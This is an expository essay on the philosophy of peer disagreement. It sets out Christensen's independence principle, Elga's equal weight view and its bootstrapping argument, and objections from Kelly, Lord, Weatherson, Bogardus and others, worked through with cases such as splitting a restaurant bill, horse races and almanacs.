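The independence requirement seems to fail if your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. You should surely dismiss this answer, but your reason would be that a share can't exceed the total, which looks like part of your own reasoning about the disputed matter.

Christensen uses a lottery case to argue that being very sure your friend's answer is wrong isn't enough to justify dismissing it. In a million-ticket lottery, each ticket has three six-digit numbers printed on it and wins if they add up to the winning number. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket in your head, compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper and find no match, so you are more than 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says that she has won. If you can rule out that she is joking, you should become much less sure that she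 has lost.

An error rate of 1% each, a figure Christensen doesn't use, shows why. If the ticket won, a one-in-a-million event happened and you added wrongly. If it lost, she added wrongly and happened to get the winning number, which is also roughly a one-in-a-million coincidence if her errors could land anywhere. The two possibilities are about equally likely, so the long odds against the ticket winning no longer favor your answer over hers.

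Christensen's verdicts depend on how each of you reached your answer. In the lottery case, you both relied on mental addition. In the $450 case, you also made the kind of common-sense check that schoolchildren learn, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she almost certainly didn't. You can therefore favour your answer because of the kind of reasoning behind it, without using that reasoning again.

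To test whether obviousness alone could justify staying confident in the restaurant case, Christensen imagines two people with savant abilities who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime. Both are extremely accurate, but each is very occasionally wrong. If you are one of them, and a number looks prime to you but not to your friend, you should lose confidence, even though your answer still looks obviously correct to you.

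Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, objects that the common-sense check was part of your original reasoning, so anyone who appeals to it breaks the rule. Christensen's distinction between using a piece of reasoning and using facts about it partly answers this objection. You could decide before seeing the bill that whoever checks an answer against the total deserves more trust. But the distinction is subtle, and most diners would just say that $450 is too much.

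### The reply to Kelly

On Kelly's 2005 view, you could ignore your friend at the restaurant if $43 really is the right answer. Christensen replies that the same argument would let you ignore seventeen dining companions who all got $45, even if they were all expert mental calculators. Someone who stayed just as confident would be grossly irrational, even if he happened to be right.

In his next case, you are a doctor who has just worked out a dosage, and you learn that someone earlier gave you a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. Nobody else has given an opinion on the dosage, but you can't rationally be confident enough in it, so you are morally obliged to have it checked. This holds even if the drug didn't affect you and you calculated correctly. Christensen treats a peer's disagreement as a milder form of the same kind of evidence.

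The drug example also bears on a different account of why people should revise their beliefs when they disagree with a peer. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that peers in a discussion are accountable to each other, which gives each a claim on the other's beliefs. In *Conciliation without Command* (2026), Chaturvedi and Kashyap reply that people have to revise their beliefs in much the same way after taking a reason-distorting drug, when they aren't accountable to anyone. Chaturvedi and Kashyap also think that you should take account of the opinion of an absent peer, who can't demand anything of you.

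Kelly had used Newcomb's problem to argue that actual dissent matters no more than possible dissent. Christensen answers that we already know peers could disagree with us, because we know we are fallible. Actual disagreement makes it more likely that we have made a mistake in this case. We can't get the same information by imagining what a peer would think, because if we have misjudged the arguments, we will probably misjudge how a rational person would respond to them. So a student who favours taking one box should be less confident in a world where the experts are divided than in one where they all agree with her.

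Christensen allows that one peer may have reasoned better than the other. If one forecaster reads the data correctly, the other misreads it, and both ignore each other's opinions, the first has made one mistake and the second has made two. In his 2011 paper, he uses a similar point against Kelly's complaint that two people could make a bad belief reasonable by averaging. Taking proper account of a peer's opinion is only one part of being rational, and it doesn't repair a bad reading of the original evidence.

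Kelly had also argued that if the evidence supports 0.2 and a peer says 0.8, the person who correctly arrived at 0.2 should end up below 0.5. Christensen agrees that an outsider who weighs the same evidence and hears both opinions should end up below 0.5, since one of the two opinions confirms her own reading. But the person who said 0.2 can't count her own opinion as a second opinion. She has only her peer to check herself against, so she should go to about 0.5. This means that people who know the same facts should end up with different credences, which may seem odd, but the drug case has the same result: if you learn that you have taken the drug, you should worry about your calculation, but other people who learn this needn't worry about theirs.

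Christensen concedes that rationality can require you to give up the belief that your original evidence best supports. If you calculated correctly, the bill and the agreed tip guarantee that the answer is $43, but you should now be far from sure of it. He compares this to other cases of misleading evidence, which reasonable people follow even though it sometimes leads them away from the truth. But he admits that here the misleading evidence counts against something you could in principle work out by thought alone. An ideally rational mind that was certain of its own perfection could ignore it. Christensen is asking what the rest of us should do when we get evidence that we aren't ideally rational.

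### Beyond exact peers

Real disagreements rarely involve perfect equals with identical evidence, but Christensen thinks the lesson mostly still applies. If two people conduct similar polls on different samples and get conflicting results, each should move towards the other's estimate, and should still move substantially if the other's sample was slightly smaller. The same applies to differences in ability. If your friend in the restaurant example above is right 98% of the time, she makes twice as many mistakes as you, but her disagreement should still lower your credence in your answer from 99% to about 66%.

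Even if rationality allows a range of responses to the same evidence, a large disagreement may show that at least one person is outside that range. But people often have impartial grounds for favouring their own judgement. You may know that you studied a question carefully while fully alert, without knowing whether the other person did.

The title of Christensen's paper refers to good news, but much of the news seems bad for philosophers. He notes that peers rarely disagree about large parts of mathematics, science and everyday life. Disagreement is common where evidence is scarce or people are bad at judging it, as in politics, religion and philosophy. Unlike van Inwagen, Christensen thinks that philosophers should often be much less confident of views that their peers reject, and says that he would have to be less sure of his own paper if half of its careful readers remained unconvinced.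 Inquiry might go better if some researchers were too attached to their own theories, but he thinks their attachment would still be irrational.

Christensen thinks the bad news is that we reason in such poor conditions, which disagreement only reveals, and the good news is that other people can help us catch our mistakes. This view is reasonable in the restaurant case, where a calculator will soon show who is right, but it is less comforting in philosophy, where we may learn that someone is wrong without ever finding out who.

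### Independence under attack

In 2011, Christensen named the first of his principles Independence and argued that it is the main difference between conciliatory and steadfast views. Under this principle, when you decide whether to change your mind in response to a disagreement, you shouldn't use the reasoning behind your initial belief to assess the other person's opinion. Without some such rule, a novice could dismiss a roomful of experts on the grounds that they had all got the answer wrong.

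Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa had objected with cases like this one. You work out the bill on paper, check it, and then redo it in several ways on a reliable calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she announces $45. Many people feel that you needn't change your belief much, and Christensen largely agrees, but he denies that you have to rely on your calculation to justify this. Two people who have checked this thoroughly hardly ever sincerely report different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, drugged, or only pretending to check. You can rule out most of these possibilities for yourself but not for her. In the original case, the obvious explanation is an ordinary slip, which you can't rule out for yourself either.

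This advantage is smaller in public controversies. As Christensen told Marshall, when large groups disagree, you know little more about the people on your side than about those on the other.

Kelly also objects with the case of a stranger who disagrees with you about one claim after another. It seems that you should eventually conclude that he is the unreliable one, and Christensen uses almanacs to show that Independence allows this. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, the other 1% are right only 1% of the time, and you are sure that yours is a good one. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and errors are independent, a single conflict with a stranger's almanac should lower your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98% to 60%. A second conflict, on another question, should raise your confidence in the first answer to about 93%, because the stranger probably has a bad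 almanac. (The percentages after each conflict are not Christensen's, but they follow from his setup.) By the seventeenth conflict, you can be almost certain of the first answer. You never have to assume that your almanac is right about any particular question, though you do need better reason to trust yours than his.

A harder case is a man in a foil hat who rejects nearly everything you believe, including your belief that you are sane. If you set aside everything he disputes, you have almost nothing left to show that you are more reliable. Christensen responds that you need to revise your belief only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is about as well placed as you are, and in this case you have hardly any. This rule avoids wholesale scepticism, but the man could also use it to ignore you, and it means that people can have less reason to listen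 to each other the more they disagree.

Lord thinks these replies miss the point. Suppose the previous tenant of your flat still gets post there, and a mail sorter believes she still lives there. You know she doesn't, because you live there and your only roommate is someone else. Independence lets you discount the sorter's opinion because you have more evidence, but it doesn't let you cite the evidence itself. Lord finds this bizarre. He says the same about a roommate who has seen everything you have and still thinks the old tenant lives there. In Lord's view, you may be able to find an independent reason to dismiss him, but you don't need one. Lord is right that people normally think this way. But in his cases your reasons are overwhelming and you are also plainly better placed, or have grounds to suspect that something is wrong with your roommate, so it is hard to tell which consideration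 matters. The case of the savants separates the two, because each finds the answer obvious but neither is better placed, and there it does seem that they should give way.

Christensen's best argument is that his more moderate opponents need something like Independence too. Nearly everyone agrees that you should lose confidence in the ordinary restaurant case. But if you calculated correctly, your reasons for $43 are conclusive, so you would stay certain if you gave them full weight alongside your friend's opinion. You can lose confidence only by setting your reasoning at least partly aside, as you must whenever you take seriously the possibility of an arithmetic mistake.

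Exactly what to set aside is still unclear. You can't ignore everything that bears on your belief, or you would have nothing left to judge your friend with. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen points out that you can't simply ignore the figures on the bill either, because if you know your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them, and the bill contains three sevens, you should take that into account. He suggests treating your initial credence like the reading on an instrument. Suppose a logician correctly becomes 99% confident in a conclusion, then learns she has taken a drug that makes such conclusions wrong 30% of the time. She should ask how likely the conclusion is, given that someone in her condition reached it, and end up about 70% confident.

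Christensen told Marshall that he still has no formulation he is happy with. The difficulty is greatest when the evidence casts doubt on all of a person's thinking, including her thinking about how to respond to that evidence. He answered "It beats me" when asked what it would be rational to believe after taking a drug that has this effect.

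## Elga and the equal weight view

Elga reaches much the same conclusions as Christensen, but he starts from the wider question of how you should use anyone's opinion, whether it comes from a friend, a weather forecaster or your own past or future self. He first considers advisors to whom you defer completely.

Suppose your local forecaster knows everything you know about the weather and more, and you trust how she handles that information. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so should you. Elga calls her an expert for you. If P is your probability function and P′ is one that she might have, then for any claim H about the weather,

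P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

Now suppose you have been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster doesn't know this, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't adopt that number, but you can still rely on her judgement by asking what she would say if she knew. An advisor you treat this way is a guru:

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is the extra information you have. If she would say 70% on learning about the seeding, you should say 70%.

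Elga uses the distinction to amend the Reflection Principle, associated with Bas van Fraassen, under which you should treat your future self as an expert. The principle fails when you expect to forget things. Suppose Joe had sushi for breakfast and knows that he won't remember it in a year. This gives him no reason to doubt it now. Elga says that Joe should instead treat his future self as a guru, and believe what that self would believe if he still had Joe's present memories. Elga adds a further correction for people who lose track of the time, such as a passenger without a watch who starts to doubt, five minutes before her train is due, that it is coming.

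Complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Most advisors deserve partial deference, and peers are the simplest case. Elga asks what you should do with an advisor's opinion once you have rated her judgement. He leaves aside how you should rate it, which he considers a huge question with different answers in different fields.

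### The view in its final form

Since peers in Elga's sense are equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, you should think it 50% likely that you are right when a peer disagrees with you. The final version of the equal weight view also covers better and worse advisors. With D for the disagreement and C for what you have learned about its circumstances, it comes to this (the notation is not Elga's):

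P_new(I am right) = P_prior(I am right | D and C).

Your "prior" opinion of this friend is what remains when you set aside your reasoning about the disputed issue and what you know of hers. It need not come earlier in time, since you may have made up your mind about the issue years before you met her. Elga compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside what the tabloids say. If you have also met Lopez, you can answer, even if you were reading the tabloids long before you met her.

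The circumstances of a disagreement about a sum might include how much coffee each of you has drunk, how sure each of you felt, and even whether the sum involves carrying a lot of ones, if you know that your friend forgets to carry them. They don't include the steps of your own calculation. If they did, you would have to redo the sum to work out who was probably right, and the view would reduce to the ordinary advice to update on everything you have learned. This restriction serves the same purpose in Elga's account as independence does in Christensen's.

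Suppose your friend is normally your peer but can't think straight in hot weather. Before looking at the question, you would have said that if you disagreed on a hot day, there was an 80% chance that she would be the one mistaken. It is a hot day and you disagree, so you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken.

Despite its name, the equal weight view can require a confidence different from the average of yours and your peer's. Suppose you and a peer are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you make mistakes independently, and you both answer yes with 90% confidence. The average is 90%. But you agree either because you are both right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or because you are both wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so you should now be about 99% confident. Elga's version of the view for credences also covers agreement, and he says it is neutral on the Uniqueness Thesis. Kelly's argument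 that the equal weight view depends on that thesis therefore works better against a rule of splitting the difference than against Elga's view.

Elga also uses the circumstances of the disagreement to explain why you can dismiss an absurd answer at the restaurant. In the draft of Christensen's paper that he quotes, your friend's answer is $280 and yours is $28. You find her answer insane, and before doing the sum you would have said that answers you find insane are usually wrong. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of your past disputes like this, Elga says you should think her just as likely to be right as you are.

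Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, supports giving peers equal weight but finds one implication of Elga's view deeply implausible. He imagines that a neuroscientist has wired your brain to Jones's, so that you have the same sensations and are equally good at reporting them. You feel excruciating pain, but Jones doubts that you are in pain. If each of you finds the other's report insane, and each has been right equally often in your past disputes, Elga's view implies that you should become much less sure that you are in pain.

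Christensen's appeal to common-sense checking doesn't help here, because you and Jones both used introspection. Bogardus suggests that you "just see" that you are in pain, as you just see that one person's share can't exceed the whole bill. In the ordinary restaurant case, by contrast, your faculties only give you an answer, much as a thermometer gives you a temperature. This is convincing about pain but less so about arithmetic, because someone who has had to back down half the time has often felt that she just saw the answer when she was wrong.

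### The bootstrapping argument

Elga's main argument starts with a race between two horses, A and B. You and a friend watch it, and beforehand you consider her as good a judge of races as you are. You think A won and she thinks B did. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you are right, you would have some evidence that you judged this race correctly and she didn't, and so some evidence that you are the better judge. Elga finds that absurd, since you have learned only that the two of you disagree.

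Favoring your own judgment looks worse over a long series of races. Suppose nobody ever tells you the results, and each time you and your friend disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. If the races are independent, the probability that you were right more often than your friend is about 85% after 10 disagreements and over 99.9% after 100. (These figures are not Elga's.) You would be practically certain that you had the better record without having checked any results.

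Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Elga takes the objection from a debate about reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. Critics point out that you could then look at one red wall after another, conclude each time that your eyes had got the colour right, and decide that your colour vision was excellent, all without any independent check.

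Elga says the same reasoning applies when two people judge a series of claims on shared evidence, and he uses it against two rival views. On the extra weight view, you may favour your own assessment because it is yours. On the right-reasons view, you may favour it if it is correct. Either view would allow you to be more than 50% confident that you are right in each disagreement, so you could come to think yourself the better judge just by comparing verdicts.

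The extra weight view seems to be in serious trouble, because your friend could use the same races to show that she is the better judge. The right-reasons view is harder to refute. In a footnote, Elga acknowledges that it permits bootstrapping only for someone who really has judged the evidence better, but he calls the conclusion absurd even then. A defender can deny that it is absurd. She can agree with Elga about the horses, as Kelly did, because the race looked different to each spectator. But someone who has correctly worked out what a hundred bodies of evidence support has compared her friend's verdicts with the evidence, and not only with her own verdicts. A teacher who marks an exam without an answer key learns in the same way which students are good at maths.

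The teacher, though, already has reason to think she is better at maths than her students. If two peers marked each other's exams, each might conclude that the other was hopeless at maths, and they couldn't settle who was right by comparing their marking. Kelly's 2005 view allows that only one of them would be justified. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a good reason to prefer Elga's view.

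David Enoch accepts a mild form of what Elga calls absurd. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that Enoch argued in 2010 that you can't step outside your own point of view. On this view, you are comparing the fact, as you see it, that A won the race with your friend's belief that B did, rather than comparing two beliefs. Enoch concludes that you may lower your trust in both yourself and your friend, but lower it more for her. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, once against the claim and once against the friend. That objection seems too quick, because Christensen's mismatched watches gave you reason to doubt both the time and the watches. But Enoch still has to explain why your friend should lose more trust than you, and the only available reason seems to be that she is wrong about the race, which is what you disagree about.

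### Spinelessness and self-trust

Elga admits that his view seems to have two unwelcome consequences. One is spinelessness. On any tricky question, the people you respect hold a wide range of opinions. If you give those opinions equal weight, you will have to think each one probably wrong and suspend judgement about most of politics and philosophy. The other is a lack of self-trust. If you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking counts for only one hundredth, so you might as well poll them instead.

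Elga mostly accepts the consequence about self-trust. If 99 people whom you consider your equals at arithmetic separately reach a different answer from yours, you should be extremely confident in theirs. He appeals to a result, usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that a large group of moderately reliable judges can be very reliable, provided they judge independently. For example, if each of 99 such judges is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

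Elga rejects the charge of spinelessness. If you and a friend disagree about 5243324 × 922, you can judge how good she is at multiplication without relying on your answer. In another of his examples, Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it if they disagree. She may think Beth is clever and honest, but she doesn't count her as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion equal weight. The people Ann does count as peers will mostly agree with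 her.

This seems to allow people to listen only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that his view concerns only how much the disagreement itself should change her opinion. He adds that few people agree with their political or philosophical allies about everything, so the view will often require them to change their opinions more than they do.

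That reply is fair when the differences are moderate, but when they are large, the view can move people's opinions further apart. Suppose Ann thinks that she is right about 70% of such questions and Beth about 30%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, Ann's probability of being right rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If Beth rates herself at 70% and Ann at 30%, she also becomes about 84% confident, but in the opposite answer. Elga accepts that disagreement with someone who has been wrong often enough should make you more confident.

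Elga also considers the objection that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about souls and rights, since Beth disputes those views too. Perhaps Ann should treat all these questions as one issue and set aside her views on all of them. He replies that she would then have no definite opinion of Beth's moral judgement. He compares this to trying to say what you think of Jennifer Lopez while setting aside the existence of the Earth, which is impossible in a way that setting aside the tabloids is not. Ann might still think that Beth is good at mathematics, but they also disagree about whether mathematical ability helps people to judge moral questions. Elga concludes that his view gives no definite verdict in such cases.

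This answers the charge that the view makes Ann suspend judgement, but it doesn't show that she may remain confident. It is also in tension with the bootstrapping argument. Ann seems to have decided that Beth is a poor judge by tallying their disagreements and assuming that Beth was usually wrong. If she had considered Beth a peer when they first argued about souls, she should have given Beth's opinion equal weight then, and she would have had no mistake to hold against Beth when they came to abortion. Elga can say that Ann never considered Beth a peer, because her moral outlook and her opinion of Beth developed together. That may be true of lifelong opponents, but some people become friends before they learn each other's politics.

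Elga applies the same reasoning to disagreements with your past self. Suppose you have just rejected a philosophical theory that you accepted years ago. Your old opinion should count for a lot if you still agree with your former self about related matters, but for very little if you have since had a religious conversion or lost your faith. The view is therefore a graded version of Reflection.

### What "equal weight" could mean formally

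Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, points out that Elga's final formula does not mention equality. Someone who already believed that she always wins arguments with a particular colleague could follow the formula without ever changing her view. The equal weighting comes from the definition of a peer. Elga denies recommending averaging in general, but Wilson argues that Elga is committed to it for people who count each other as peers on the issue, because he offers no other way to calculate their new credences.

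When peers average their credences, the result can depend on whether they do so before or after taking account of other evidence. In Wilson's example, two peers know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has credence 0.8 that it is biased and the other 0.2. The coin lands heads. If they average first and then take account of the toss, both end up at 0.667. If they take account of the toss first, they move to 0.889 and 0.333, which average to 0.611. If they learn of the toss and the disagreement at the same time, averaging doesn't determine which figure they should adopt.

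Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, found something stranger. Imagine, to put one of their examples in terms of weather, two forecasters who both think that wind makes rain slightly less likely:

| | Chance of rain | Chance of rain if it is windy |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 40% | 33% |
| Second forecaster | 70% | 69% |
| After averaging | 55% | 59% |

When the forecasters average their credences in each combination of wind and rain, both come to think that wind makes rain more likely, although they had agreed beforehand that it doesn't. Jehle and Fitelson show that people can avoid such results by averaging approximately, but then they can't always reach exact agreement while moving by equal amounts.

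These problems affect Elga only if Wilson is right that Elga is committed to averaging. If you treat a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence and update on it in the ordinary Bayesian way, the order in which you take in the evidence makes no difference. But then you need to know how likely your peer was to hold that opinion if the claim is true and how likely if it is false, which you can't work out from the words "equal weight" alone.

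### When peers reject the view itself

Plantinga had complained that Gutting's principle counted against itself, and the equal weight view is open to the same objection, since many able philosophers reject it. Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) reprints a note from around New Year 2007 that develops this objection into a charge of incoherence. In the note's example, Apollo and Telemachus have heard the same rumours about whether an injured baseball star will play. Apollo's credence that the star will play is 0.7, which the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. Apollo has just been persuaded of the equal weight view, so he moves to 0.5.

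Then Telemachus and another friend argue for the right-reasons view. Apollo considers them his peers in philosophy, so his credence in the equal weight view falls to 0.5 as well. He is now evenly divided between a theory on which his credence about the player should be 0.5 and one on which it should be 0.7, so it seems he should settle on 0.6. But the equal weight view still requires 0.5. Weatherson now thinks his argument works against one possible motivation for the view, not directly against the view itself.

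Bogardus replies that people who accept the equal weight view can just see on reflection that it is true, so they needn't defer to those who don't. This doesn't help much, because Telemachus thought it was obvious that a rational person believes what a rational person believes.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007, in print 2010), Elga conceded that unrestricted conciliatory views "stand refuted". He turned to a partly conciliatory view, on which you should give ground about many things but not about how to respond to disagreement. He denied that this exception was arbitrary, because any fundamental rule for forming beliefs gives inconsistent advice if it ever recommends a competing rule over itself. He compared such a rule to a consumer magazine, which always has to rate itself first because its editors can't recommend one toaster while claiming that a magazine with contrary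 recommendations gives better advice.

Weatherson thinks Elga exempts the wrong beliefs from deference. Suppose everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person says that it contains four pieces of fruit, and a peer says five. On Elga's view, the person who said four should partly defer to her peer, but a philosopher with a theory about how she should respond needn't defer to anyone about that theory. Yet philosophers are far more likely to be wrong about how she should respond than she is about the fruit.

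Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, raises a similar problem. People reach the partly conciliatory view, like any other philosophical view, through long and fallible reasoning. To remain certain of it when better philosophers reject it, you would have to think you were unusually reliable on this one topic, or just lucky, and you have no good reason to think either.

Elga also argues that the charge of incoherence proves too much. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach an answer, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard and independently reached the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But clever people could reject the principle that you should, and it would then face the same charge as the equal weight view. Most steadfast views are also open to the charge, since their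 defenders usually allow that disagreement should sometimes lower your confidence a little.

Christensen points out that the charge depends on the extra assumption that your confidence in a claim should fit your beliefs about how confident it is rational to be. Without it, Apollo could consistently keep his credence about the player at 0.5 while doubting the theory that led him there. Christensen doesn't want to drop the assumption, because much of the case for giving way to peers depends on it. He thinks that the assumption and the demand that we take evidence of our own mistakes seriously both express genuine ideals, but that in some situations nobody can fully satisfy both.

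Philosophers still press the objection. In *No hope for conciliationism*, Dixon (2024) concludes that conciliatory views probably can't escape it and that we should abandon them. Christensen's answer seems better than exempting one's own theory from doubt, but he has no formula for deciding which ideal should give way, so he can't tell Apollo whether to have a credence of 0.5 or 0.6.
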